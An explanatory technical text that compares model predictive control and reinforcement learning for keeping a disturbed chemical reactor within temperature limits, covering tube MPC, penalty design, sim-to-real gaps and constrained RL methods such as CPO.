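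The standard remedy is a terminal set. The designer picks a simple backup rule and a set of states in which that rule respects every limit and keeps the system inside the set. The optimisation must then end each predicted sequence inside the set. For the reactor, the backup rule could be u = 0.5x and the terminal set |x| ≤ 4, where u never exceeds what the valve can deliver. For a larger linear plant, the designer only has to check the limits over a finite number of steps under the backup rule. In Cannon's two-state example, four steps were enough to show that the limits would always hold.

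The terminal set ensures that if the controller has a valid plan at one step, it has one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. Suppose the controller has a valid ten-minute plan at 10:00. At 10:01, it can keep the nine unused actions and add the backup rule's action at the end. The nine actions respect the limits because they did so in the 10:00 plan. That plan ended in the terminal set, where the backup action is allowed and keeps the state inside the set. So a valid plan exists at 10:01 and, by the same argument, at every minute after that.

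The controller can also use the leftover plan if the optimiser runs out of time. Cannon gives a typical solution time of about 2 milliseconds for a linear problem with ten variables and 100 constraints, but around 10 seconds for a nonlinear pendulum problem with ten variables. The nonlinear solver may also stop at a suboptimal plan, but any valid plan keeps the system within its limits. A predictive safety filter uses the same idea to check actions proposed by another controller.

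*Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that recursive feasibility does not imply that the plant approaches its setpoint. Proving that requires a second argument, about cost. If the objective includes the cost of following the backup rule indefinitely after the horizon, the leftover plan's cost equals the old plan's cost minus the cost of the minute already spent. The new optimal plan cannot have a higher cost than the leftover plan, so the optimal cost falls every minute and serves as a Lyapunov function.

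A longer horizon mainly widens the range of safe starting points. With a perfect model and no disturbance, a five-minute plan can bring the reactor into the terminal set from 10.1 °C and a ten-minute plan from 13.8 °C. The effect on running cost can be tiny. In one of Cannon's examples, lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten lowered the predicted cost from 295.2 to 286.6. The actual cost fell only from 286.7 to 286.6, because replanning at every step had already made up nearly all the difference with the shorter horizon.

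The figure of 13.8 °C is suspect because no controller can guarantee recovery from above 10 °C. The theorem behind it is correct, but it assumes w = 0.

### Tightened constraints for bounded disturbances

Robust MPC plans for every disturbance within the bound. If the plan is a fixed list of actions, the margin needed for the worst case grows with the length of the plan. The possible error is 1 °C after one minute, 2.1 °C after two minutes and 15.9 °C after ten minutes. The ten-minute error is larger than the distance from the setpoint to the limit, so no fixed ten-minute list of actions can guarantee that the temperature stays within the limit.

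In reality, the controller will react to each new measurement, and the predictions should take this into account. Let z be the temperature in an undisturbed plan and v its planned action. The valve then receives

u = v + 0.5(x − z),

and the gap between the real and planned temperatures follows the rule from the start of this section: it is multiplied by 0.6 each minute and then changes by at most 1. If it is at most 2.5 °C at the start, it never exceeds 2.5 °C. The real temperature stays in a band around the plan, which gives this method the name tube MPC. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, describe it as planning with a bundle of trajectories instead of a single one.

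The designer tightens the plan's limits to leave room for the tube. The planned temperature must stay within 15 − 2.5 = 12.5 °C. The planned action must stay within 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.75, because the correction may need the other 1.25. With a suitable terminal set, the leftover-plan argument applies to the undisturbed plan, and its conclusion also holds for the real reactor because the reactor stays inside the tube. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) proves a similar result for nonlinear plants. It shows that if the problem has a solution at the start, it always has one, and the plant stays within its limits under every disturbance in the bound. The method's terminal set must remain invariant despite both the disturbance and the error from approximating the plant by a linear model inside that set.

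Tightening makes the controller conservative. With v = 0.5z as the backup rule, the terminal set shrinks to |z| ≤ 1.5. A ten-minute horizon then covers starting temperatures up to about 7.7 °C, and a twenty-minute horizon up to 9.1 °C. The invariant set implies that the reactor can also be kept safe from 9.5 °C, but this design cannot prove it. A backup rule that uses all 0.75 units of planned action whenever necessary would allow a terminal set of |z| ≤ 7.5 and recover the full 10 °C. On a plant with many interacting states, such a set is much harder to find.

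Published simulations show the same trade-off. In *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025), tube MPC kept a stirred-tank reactor in its terminal set even though the feed concentration, which strongly affects the plant, varied by up to ±0.5 mol/l. *Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control of anaerobic co-digestion* (2026) found that tube MPC handled measurement noise and wrong reaction parameters better than ordinary MPC, but that a tube computed in advance may be overly conservative. The planned next step is a trial on a small pilot plant. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) applies a related method to a simulated exothermic reactor, whose temperature must follow a heating profile within a tolerance that narrows from 24 degrees to 4.

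How much conservatism is reasonable depends on the disturbance. If w were drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1 each minute, the chance of ten draws in a row above 0.9 would be about one in ten trillion, and a design that prepares for this would sacrifice performance unnecessarily. But a warm batch of feed can routinely keep w above 0.9 for ten minutes.

### Industrial MPC and the missing theorem

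Much of the MPC in industry has had neither a terminal set nor a tube. The best-known survey is old. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, counted more than 4,600 applications up to 1999, with two-thirds of the classified ones in refining. They found that no commercial product made full use of the theory that guarantees stability with a perfect model, and that only one vendor let engineers use estimates of model error in the design. The other vendors relied on simulation, which cannot cover every combination of active limits.

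Most of these products treated limits on temperatures, pressures and other outputs as soft, which means the optimiser may break them but incurs a penalty for doing so. Vendors had good reason to do this, because after a large disturbance a problem with hard output limits may have no solution, and the controller then has no action to apply. With soft limits the optimisation always has a solution, but this solution may include a violation. For example, at 14 °C with a disturbance of +1, a softened controller on the reactor applies full cooling, which is the right action, and continues to do so as the temperature passes 15 °C. A vendor therefore cannot cite the feasibility theorem as evidence that such a product is safe.

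Qin and Badgwell report that one industrial MPC product switched itself off if its plan did not end near the intended steady state, and two did so as soon as a critical measurement failed. A safety case for industrial MPC therefore has to cover the loops that control the process after the MPC switches off. Qin and Badgwell also report that the products generally failed to detect a sensor that drifted while its readings stayed within the normal range.

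MPC also gives plants an economic reason to run near their limits, since its main benefit, according to Qin and Badgwell, is that better control lets operators move a setpoint closer to a constraint. On the reactor, a proportional gain of 0.5 keeps the temperature within 2.5 °C of the setpoint, so the setpoint can be as high as 7.5 °C without the temperature leaving the invariant set. A gain of 1.1 keeps it within 1 °C and allows a setpoint of 9 °C. Both designs have the same guarantee, but with the second the reactor spends much more time near the edge of the set, where an error in the model matters most.

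### When an assumption fails

If a reactor at 10 °C meets a disturbance of +1.5 instead of +1, the next readings at full cooling are 10.5, 11.1, 11.7, 12.3, 13.1, 13.9, 14.7 and 15.7 °C. The reactor crosses the limit after eight minutes, even though the controller applied the cooling the proof required. At a disturbance bound of 2, the invariant set shrinks to the setpoint alone.

An error in the growth factor is worse. If the factor is 1.25 instead of 1.1, the set shrinks to 1/0.25 = 4 °C. A reactor at 10 °C then crosses the limit in three minutes with the disturbance at +1, and full cooling would not bring it back even with no disturbance. The proportional rule u = 0.5x would still keep a reactor that started near its setpoint within 4 °C, but the valve is fully open at that point, so no further cooling is available.

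The valve may also be weaker than the model assumes. When the valve's limits and the disturbance are included, the proportional rule is guaranteed to hold the reactor only if the valve delivers at least 70% of the intended cooling. At 60%, a steady disturbance of +1 is enough to cause a runaway even if the reactor starts at the setpoint. Control engineers usually measure tolerance to this kind of error with the gain margin, which is how far the actuator's effect can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin makes the rule look more robust because it comes from a linear analysis that ignores both the valve's limits and the disturbance. In that analysis, the loop remains stable until the valve delivers only 20% of the intended cooling.

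An optimal design may not tolerate such errors. When every state is measured, continuous-time LQR has a guaranteed margin large enough that the loop remains stable even if the actuator loses half its effect. Most plants have states that no sensor measures, so engineers combine LQR with a Kalman filter, which estimates the states from noisy measurements. The combination, called LQG, is optimal for a linear plant with Gaussian noise, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margins.

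Doyle's proof is a counterexample, an unstable plant with two states and one measurement. The design depends on two numbers, the penalty on deviations and the strength of the disturbance. With both at 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6% stronger than the model assumes. With both at 1,000, an error of less than 0.1% is enough to make it unstable. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design, not that LQG is unusable. The same applies to any controller justified only by being optimal for its model.

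### Models identified from data

Because the guarantees depend heavily on the model, recent research tries to derive both the model and its error bound from plant data. Berberich and Allgöwer review methods that skip the model. For a linear plant, one recording with sufficiently varied inputs determines every other possible response, so the optimiser can predict directly from the recorded data. For the reactor and a ten-minute horizon, 23 one-minute readings could be enough. If the data are free of noise, the controller takes the same actions as ordinary MPC and, with a suitable terminal constraint, has the same guarantees. But the reactor's data include the unknown disturbance, so predictions from them would need an error margin too.

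Set-membership learning provides such a margin by keeping every model consistent with the data. Suppose that in two tests at 8 °C with full cooling, the next readings were 7.4 and 6.1 °C. If the disturbance is at most 1, the first test puts the growth factor between 1.05 and 1.30, and the second puts it between 0.89 and 1.14. Only values from 1.05 to 1.14 fit both. The worst of these gives an invariant set of about 7.3 °C, which the engineer can guarantee without knowing the true factor. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) applies this principle to MPC by minimising a bound on the worst cost over all models in the set. It proves recursive feasibility if the set includes the true plant.

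The example also shows two difficulties. First, the tests took place 8 °C from the setpoint, outside the range eventually certified, and tests nearer the setpoint would have narrowed down the growth factor much less. A single reading at 1 °C leaves an interval of width 2 for the growth factor. Second, the data cannot establish the disturbance bound. If the true disturbance in one of the tests was 1.5, the calculation may have excluded the true growth factor, and the guarantee would then not cover the real plant. Adaptive control, which keeps updating its estimates while the plant runs, depends on similar assumptions.

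*Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) gives a theorem for tube MPC with a model identified from data. If the controller's optimization problem has a solution when the controller takes over, and the model error stays within its bound, then the problem has a solution at every later step and the estimated state stays within its limits. The theorem also bounds the action, but if this bound is above the actuator's limit of 1,100, the theorem does not rule out clipping, and the designer has to check for it on the running loop.

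The choice of model can also invalidate the leftover-plan argument. Some learned predictors avoid compounding small errors by using a separate model for each step ahead, such as one for the next minute and another for two minutes ahead. The prediction for 10:05 made at 10:00 may then disagree with the one made at 10:01, so a plan that was valid a minute ago may no longer be valid. Steffen and Cannon (2026), in *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability*, restore the guarantee by checking in advance whether the new problem is sure to have a solution. If the check fails, the controller falls back on the prediction sets it has already certified.

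## Training a controller by standard reinforcement learning

Standard RL only needs a model that a computer can run, whereas tube MPC and invariant sets need one simple enough to calculate with. Engineers can therefore use simulators too complex for MPC, but training produces a neural network and a score, and neither gives a bound on the temperature.

### From simulator to frozen policy

The first step is to build a simulator, because plant data alone are rarely enough. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* that old records may describe a plant that has since aged or been modified, and that new experiments are slow and often stop production. For the reactor, the simulator is the equation x′ = 1.1x − u + w, with w drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. The policy will depend on this rule for drawing w, which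 is also an assumption.

The next step is to choose what the policy observes. If it observes only the current temperature, it cannot distinguish a random one-minute rise from the effect of an hour of warm feed. Even a well-trained policy would then leave the temperature about 1 °C too high under a steady disturbance of +1. Bloor and colleagues note in their survey that standard RL does not inherently remove such steady errors. Adding recent readings and actions to the observation can help, provided the simulator also includes steady disturbances.

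The action is the valve position, from −2 to 2, and the reward is −x², calculated from the new reading. The engineer then trains the policy, freezes it and tests it on runs not used in training.

### Soft actor-critic, step by step

Standard RL searches for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and E is an average over starting states, disturbances and the policy's own random choices. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, maximises J plus a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy trying different actions.

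SAC trains two kinds of network. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic*, q(x, u), estimates the total discounted reward from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards. Vernade and colleagues describe the training loop for a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. On the reactor, it would work like this:

1. The actor outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for the current observation. The program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution and applies u = 2 tanh(μ + σε), which always lies between −2 and 2.
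2. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a buffer. For Half-Cheetah, the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, and the first 100 actions are random.
3. The program picks 256 stored steps at random. For each, it computes the target r + γq(x′, u′), where u′ is an action the current policy might take next, and moves q(x, u) slightly towards it.
4. It adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly, then returns to the first step.

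Suppose the reactor is at 3 °C, the action is 1 and the disturbance is 0.2. The next reading is 2.5 °C, so the reward is −6.25. If γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next step is −20, the target is −26.05. If the critic's previous estimate for this state and action was −30, the update raises it a little.

SAC also includes the randomness bonus in the target. It trains two critics to counter overestimation and computes targets from a slowly changing copy of the critics. After training, engineers usually remove the random draw and apply u = 2 tanh(μ).

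The experiments below also use three related algorithms. DDPG and its successor TD3 train policies that output a single action instead of a distribution. PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from fresh runs of the current policy. It stabilises training by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities so that no single update changes the policy too much, but this does not limit the valve or the temperature.

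### What theory offers

The strongest convergence results are for small problems. Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table with an entry for each state-action pair, converges to the optimal policy if the controller tries every pair infinitely often during training. On the reactor, those pairs include closing the valve at 14.9 °C, so the controller can safely meet this condition only in a simulator.

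Far fewer theoretical results apply to neural networks. Vernade and colleagues point out that the critic's update can diverge and that SAC and TD3 have no convergence guarantee.

Even if training did find the optimum, the proof would cover only average reward. On the reactor, the optimal policy for the reward −x² is u = 1.1x, clipped at the valve's limits. This policy happens to be safe, because it meets both conditions for staying within 10 °C indefinitely. But a trained network only approximates it, and errors in states the network rarely visits barely affect its score. A nearly optimal policy keeps the reactor within about 1 °C of its setpoint and almost never reaches 9 °C. A network that outputs 0 at 9 °C, where safety requires u to be at least 0.9, therefore loses almost no expected reward.

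### Clipping bounds the valve, not the temperature

The tanh function in SAC guarantees that the valve command stays between −2 and 2. This protects the valve but not the reactor. As shown earlier, a policy stuck at −2 would still push the reactor past its limit.

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated process-control problems, includes a stirred-tank reactor whose temperature was supposed to stay between 321 and 327 K. The policy could set the cooling-water temperature only between 295 and 302 K. A DDPG policy trained only to follow concentration setpoints had a violation rate of 7.27%. A second policy, trained with a fixed penalty for violations, had a rate of 0.03%.

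The paper defines this rate as a share of episodes, but a rate of 0.03% is impossible with only 50 test episodes. The figure does match one violation in 3,000 time steps (50 episodes of 60 steps), or about one in 21 hours of simulated operation. That is a large improvement, but the test was too short to show whether the controller meets the rates that safety standards require.

### A fixed price for crossing the limit

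Suppose running the reactor hotter adds one unit of reward per minute and each crossing of the limit subtracts 1,000. If hotter operation leads to a crossing with probability p per minute, its expected net gain per minute is 1 − 1,000p. This is positive whenever p is below one in 1,000, so even a perfectly trained policy could cross the limit almost once every 1,000 minutes, or about 1.4 times a day.

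A higher penalty lowers the tolerated rate of crossings, to one in 69 days at 100,000 units. The highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows is one dangerous failure in about 11 years. Reaching it would require a penalty 6 million times the extra reward per minute from running hotter.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in plants without random disturbances, a large enough finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can be avoided, provided the time between the point of no return and the failure is bounded. The minimum penalty depends on the plant, and engineers usually cannot compute it. It grows exponentially with the delay before failure, because discounting shrinks distant penalties. A penalty ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99, but only 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

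For plants with random behaviour, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a threshold for the penalty on reaching an unsafe state. Above this threshold, the optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching such a state, though that probability may still be above zero. The threshold is higher when ordinary rewards have a wider range, when the longest expected time to the end of a run is greater, and when actions have less influence on whether the run ends safely.

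A fixed penalty also cannot reliably produce a chosen level of risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that is safe and one that earns a reward but leads to failure. The requirement allows the risky action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same score, so training could settle on any of them. Constrained RL adjusts the penalty during training, but the example shows that even the correct penalty does not by itself guarantee a policy that meets the requirement.

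Large penalties also make learning harder. Suppose the penalty is 100,000 and the policy crosses the limit once in 100,000 minutes. SAC's buffer then contains about one crossing, and a batch of 256 steps has a 0.3% chance of including it. Nearly every update is therefore computed without the penalty, and the rare update that includes it has an enormous error. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that large penalty coefficients amplify the variance of the updates and can make policies overly conservative. In *ROSARL*'s test on a small grid with a lava square, small penalties left the policy unsafe and large ones lengthened training.

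*Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) tested different penalty weights. The policy violated its limits more often with a tenth of the weight that the paper's theory recommends, and stayed within them with ten times the recommended weight but needed more control actions to complete the task.

Crossings are common early in training, so a penalty teaches the policy to avoid the most frequent ones. But a training run of 50,000 minutes has less than a 1% chance of containing an event that occurs once in 11 years, and the penalty for such an event has no effect if it never occurs in training.

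### How trained policies fail

Exploration is the most obvious danger. With random valve positions, the reactor would more often than not cross its limit within 25 minutes, so training on the plant would cause trips and violations in the first hours. SAC needed about 200,000 steps to learn to make Half-Cheetah run, which would take 139 days on the reactor at one step a minute. Training in a simulator avoids the danger of exploration, but the real plant behaves differently from the simulator.

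A policy that is optimal in the simulator can perform badly on the real reactor. Suppose the simulator supplies each temperature reading immediately, but the real reactor's readings arrive a minute late. The simulator's optimal rule, u = 1.1x, then makes the temperature swing by about 2 °C in each direction every six minutes, even without a disturbance. The temperature still settles under the gentler rules u = 0.5x and u = 0.7x. The second is roughly optimal if the reward also penalizes valve action by subtracting u², so a term that seems to be about saving cooling water also determines whether the policy tolerates a delay.

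In *Quantifying and Visualizing Sim-to-Real Gaps*, Kawachi (2025) observed similar persistent oscillations on a two-wheeled balancing robot with a 110:1 gearbox. They occurred even though the policy had been trained with *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's parameters between runs so that the policy does not depend on one set of values. Kawachi then measured how strongly a working controller on the real robot responded to each sensor reading, penalised the network for responding differently, and gave it the current plant parameters. The resulting controller settled about as fast on the robot as in simulation.

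Domain randomization improves average performance over the parameters it samples, but it does not prove that the policy is safe for all of them. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) says that policies trained in simulation rarely transfer to a physical system without further tuning. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports that a policy trained only in a simulated house controlled the real one with minor comfort violations in one zone. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), continued training on the physical heating system brought no improvement, so the tests used the policy trained offline.

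A policy that performs well under its training conditions can also fail in states outside them. In the PC-Gym experiments, Bloor and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG policies on a reactor whose inlet temperature could step to any value between 330 and 370 K. SAC performed better within that range, with an average shortfall of 77 against a near-ideal controller, compared with 139 for DDPG. At 375 K, 5 K outside the range, SAC reacted too aggressively and caused a large spike in reactor temperature. Its shortfall rose to 525, worse than DDPG's 408.

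The training buffer can also lose its record of unusual states. As the policy improves, the reactor stays near its setpoint, and after 100,000 steps newer data has overwritten the early excursions. Starting some training runs at 8 or 9 °C would keep such states in the data. This is easy with one temperature but much harder on a plant with dozens of interacting variables.

Errors in the reward are harder to notice because the score looks good. Suppose each training run lasts two days but ends early if the reactor crosses its limit, with reward −x² and no discounting. The best possible controller loses about 960 units, because the disturbance moves every reading. A policy that holds the valve at −2 crosses the limit in about six minutes and loses only about 660 units on average before the run ends, so it scores better than the best controller. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best controller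 would lose only about 33 units, and crossing the limit would no longer score better.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) analyses a related error in training robots. A violation raises the probability that the run ends, which scales down all rewards, including the penalties for other bad behaviour such as high joint power. A severe violation can cancel those penalties entirely. The paper avoids this by making every reward term positive or zero, so that ending a run early can only reduce the score.

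Training results can depend on the random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the exploration noise. Gu trained 50 policies with each of three algorithms on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with three actions, delayed effects and penalties for energy use and wear. With TD3 and DDPG, the runs fell into two groups, those that solved the problem and those that got stuck. One failed TD3 policy drove the output to 100 instead of the target of 70. Reporting only the best run would hide this variation. A company that retrains its controller also cannot assume that the new policy will resemble the old one.

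### Comparisons with PID and MPC

*PC-Gym* was an early attempt to compare algorithms on standard process-control problems. It trained SAC, DDPG and PPO for 50,000 steps on each of four simulated plants, with default settings and a single seed. The benchmark was a nonlinear MPC controller with a perfect model and advance knowledge of the disturbances, which no real controller could match. The table shows how far each policy's median normalised score fell below the benchmark's, so smaller values are better.

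| Plant | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four connected tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

All three algorithms came close on the stirred-tank reactor but left large errors on the four tanks, and none was best on every plant. Repeating the training could change the rankings, because each algorithm had only one seed.

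In a harder test in 2025, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* compared RL with nonlinear MPC and a manually tuned recipe on a simulated polymerisation reactor with ten states, three inputs and several hard limits. Of 288 policies trained to control the inputs directly, using different rewards and settings, only 58 finished all 50 test batches within the five-hour limit, and only two of those violated the hard limits in fewer than 5% of states. The better of the two violated them in 1.54% of states and was slower than the manual recipe. Nonlinear MPC with the exact model was the fastest.

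RL did much better in the same study when it chose the recipe's parameters and the gains of the PID loops. These policies finished batches more than an hour faster than the manual recipe, with no violations in the 50 test batches. The result favours giving RL a structure that engineers already trust, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6% of batches, at 95% confidence.

Gu's comparison, funded by the control company Liveline Technologies, supports the same conclusion. An ordinary PI controller (PID without the derivative term) scored −291.56 and the best TD3 policy scored −204.92, where values closer to zero are better. But the PI controller adjusted only one of the three actions and left the other two at neutral settings. When Gu fixed those two at the values TD3 had found and retuned the PI controller, it scored −203.46. The improvement therefore came from two constant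 settings, both at the ends of their ranges, which a simple search might have found.

Evidence from real buildings is more favourable but limited. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an RL controller that matched an ideal MPC's temperature control in simulation but used 29% more energy. During a two-month cooling season in a real building, it improved temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. An earlier review they cite found that only 11% of studies of RL for building control involved a real building. Buildings are also low-risk systems to control, because violating a limit usually causes discomfort rather than an explosion.

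### Where standard RL has an advantage

The clearest advantage of RL is speed at run time. A typical network in the polymerisation study, with two hidden layers of 50 units, needs only about 3,000 multiplications to choose an action, while nonlinear MPC can take seconds. RL optimises during training, so even a day of computation does not delay the controller's actions.

RL can also learn from simulators that are hard to optimise over, such as those with abrupt switches or random behaviour. The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a policy for biological processes that outperformed nonlinear MPC in three simulated case studies, with much less computation during operation. The designers trained it first on an approximate model and then from batch to batch, so that it could adapt to the difference between model and plant. MPC with a perfect model, as in *PC-Gym*, is therefore a demanding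 benchmark, and the gap may shrink or reverse when both controllers use an imperfect model.

A third advantage is the long horizon. MPC plans over a fixed number of steps, while the critic's estimate covers all future rewards. This helps when the benefit of an action comes much later, as when a plant is scheduled around changing electricity prices. The discount factor γ still limits how far ahead the policy effectively plans. At γ = 0.99 and one step a minute, a reward eight hours away has less than 1% of its original weight, so planning over a whole shift requires a higher γ or longer steps.

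## Adding constraints to the learning

With a fixed penalty, the engineer has to guess how large the penalty for a violation should be. In constrained RL, the engineer instead sets a limit on violations, and training searches for the highest reward within that limit.

### Reward, cost and budget

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) extends standard RL with a cost c for each step, separate from the reward r, and a budget d for the expected total cost. The problem is to maximise

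E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

For the reactor, the cost could be 1 for each minute outside ±15 °C and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, a reactor that is always outside this limit has the largest possible discounted cost, 1/(1 − γ) = 100. An average of one minute a day outside the limit, spread evenly, corresponds to a budget of 100/1,440, or about 0.07.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for keeping cost and reward separate because nobody can check before training which penalty matches a given safety specification. They also expect a cost function to carry over between tasks better than a reward. For example, the reactor's 15 °C limit stays the same when the product's price changes, but a penalty weight would need retuning.

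One objection is that the engineer can get the cost function wrong just as easily as the reward. A cost function that counts only minutes outside ±15 °C assigns no cost to 14.9 °C, even though no controller can guarantee recovery from above 10 °C. Counting every minute outside ±10 °C would be better, but finding the 10 °C limit required a model.

If the plant has few states and a known model, linear programming solves the problem exactly. The methods below are for neural-network policies, where that isn't possible.

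### Learning the price of a violation

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint back into a penalty but adjust its size during training. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the *multiplier*. After each round of training, the program measures the expected cost J and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d)),

where α is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

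Suppose the reactor has a normal mode with no violations and a hotter mode that earns 20 more units a day but spends an average of 4 minutes a day above the limit. The budget is one minute a day, without discounting, and α is 1.2. In each round, training finds the better mode for the current λ, which is the hotter one whenever λ is below 5.

| Round | λ | Mode chosen | Minutes above limit per day | New λ |
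|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | hotter | 4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.6 | hotter | 4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 7.2 | normal | 0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | normal | 0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | hotter | 4 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 8.4 | normal | 0 | 7.2 |

From round 5 on, training picks the hotter mode once every four rounds. The average over those rounds is exactly one minute a day, but an engineer who freezes the policy after round 5 gets one that uses four times the budget. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 5 but doesn't stop the switching. The best policy for this CMDP is a random one that runs the hotter mode on a quarter of all days.

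A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the multiplier still lags behind it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The Lagrangian method kept roughly to its budget until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose too sharply for the multiplier to keep up. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its budget but could greatly reduce its reward.

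The multiplier update accumulates past error, like the integral term of a PID controller. Some later methods add the other two PID terms to damp the oscillation. These terms help less when the budget is zero, because the measured cost is never negative, so the basic update can never lower λ. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that the result then depends heavily on the starting value of λ. The policy stays unsafe if that value is too low and may remain permanently overcautious if it is too high.

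*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the Lagrangian method ensures safety once the policy has converged but does not guarantee it during training. Safety here means that the expected cost stays within budget. In practice, training stops after a finite number of rounds and costs are estimated from samples, so even the convergence result may not apply to the frozen policy.

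### Constrained policy optimization and its bound

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method Achiam and colleagues introduced, aims to keep every policy near its budget during training as well. Each update works like this:

1. The program runs the current policy and estimates its reward and cost.
2. It estimates how small changes to the network's weights would affect both.
3. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one.
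4. If no such change exists, it takes a *recovery step*, which only reduces cost.
5. It shrinks the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints.

"Close" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most δ. If the policy draws valve positions with a standard deviation of 0.2, δ = 0.01 lets the mean position move by about 0.03 on a typical visit. But because δ limits only the average over visited states, the mean position could move by 0.9 in states that make up a thousandth of all visits, if it changed nowhere else. At 9 °C, a drop of 0.9 would remove all the cooling the reactor needs to stay in its invariant set.

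For an update that solves step 3 exactly, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε measures how much the new policy's choice of a single action can change the expected future cost, in the state where this matters most. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the added term is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 1/0.0001 ≈ 1,400.

The largest possible cost is 100, so the bound permits a policy that is always outside its limit. Reducing the added term to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller, and even 1 is far above the reactor's budget of 0.07. An ε of 1 is not pessimistic for the reactor, because the future cost can differ by tens of units in a state where one valve movement determines whether the reactor recovers or runs away.

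CPO may still work well, because the bound covers the worst possible plant for those values of δ, γ and ε. In that plant, a slightly different action leads to different states, where the policy has also changed for the worse, and the errors build up over the whole horizon. This is why 1 − γ is squared. On most plants, feedback corrects small changes in the action, and the predicted cost is accurate for small steps. An engineer can't tell from the formula whether a particular plant is one of these.

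The program also departs from the update in the theorem by replacing the reward and cost with linear approximations estimated from samples. If the reactor policy violates its limit on one day in 100 and each update uses 20 one-day runs, there is an 82% chance that no run contains a violation. When none does, the estimated cost is zero for every change to the policy, and the program optimizes reward as if there were no constraint.

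Achiam and colleagues partly address this with *cost shaping*, which adds the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, so that the cost rises before a violation. In their experiments, CPO held the cost close to its limit on every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. These results are evidence about the simulated robots tested, and the bound adds almost nothing to that evidence.

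### Safety critics and recovery policies

A cost that appears only after a violation gives little warning. A *safety critic* is a network that estimates from the current state how likely a violation is and how soon it will come. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) trains one to estimate a value F. In the all-or-nothing version, F is 1 in a state that violates the limit. In any other state, F is γ times its expected value in the next state. If a violation is certain in N minutes, F = γᴺ.

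With γ = 0.99, a reactor that will cross its limit in six minutes has F = 0.94. For a plant without random disturbances, Hao and colleagues prove that the exact F is zero only where the policy keeps the plant within its limits forever, so the states where F is zero form an invariant set for that policy. A trained network only approximates F. If its error is 0.001, its output can't be used to distinguish a state that is safe forever from one that leads to a violation after 11½ hours or more. The published method also uses a smoothed measure of violation that is never exactly zero, so an engineer has to choose a small threshold.

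During training, Hao and colleagues use the critic to find the direction in which changing the policy would reduce risk. If this direction conflicts with the one that raises reward, the program removes the part of each that opposes the other and combines the remainders. They prove that, with exact gradients, a small enough step in the combined direction raises reward and reduces risk. The proof does not cover errors from the critic or from sampling.

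In a simulated emergency-braking task, this policy stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states, at an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped in time, but its cost was 39% above the optimum, probably because it braked too cautiously. Three other constrained methods hit the obstacle from at least one starting state.

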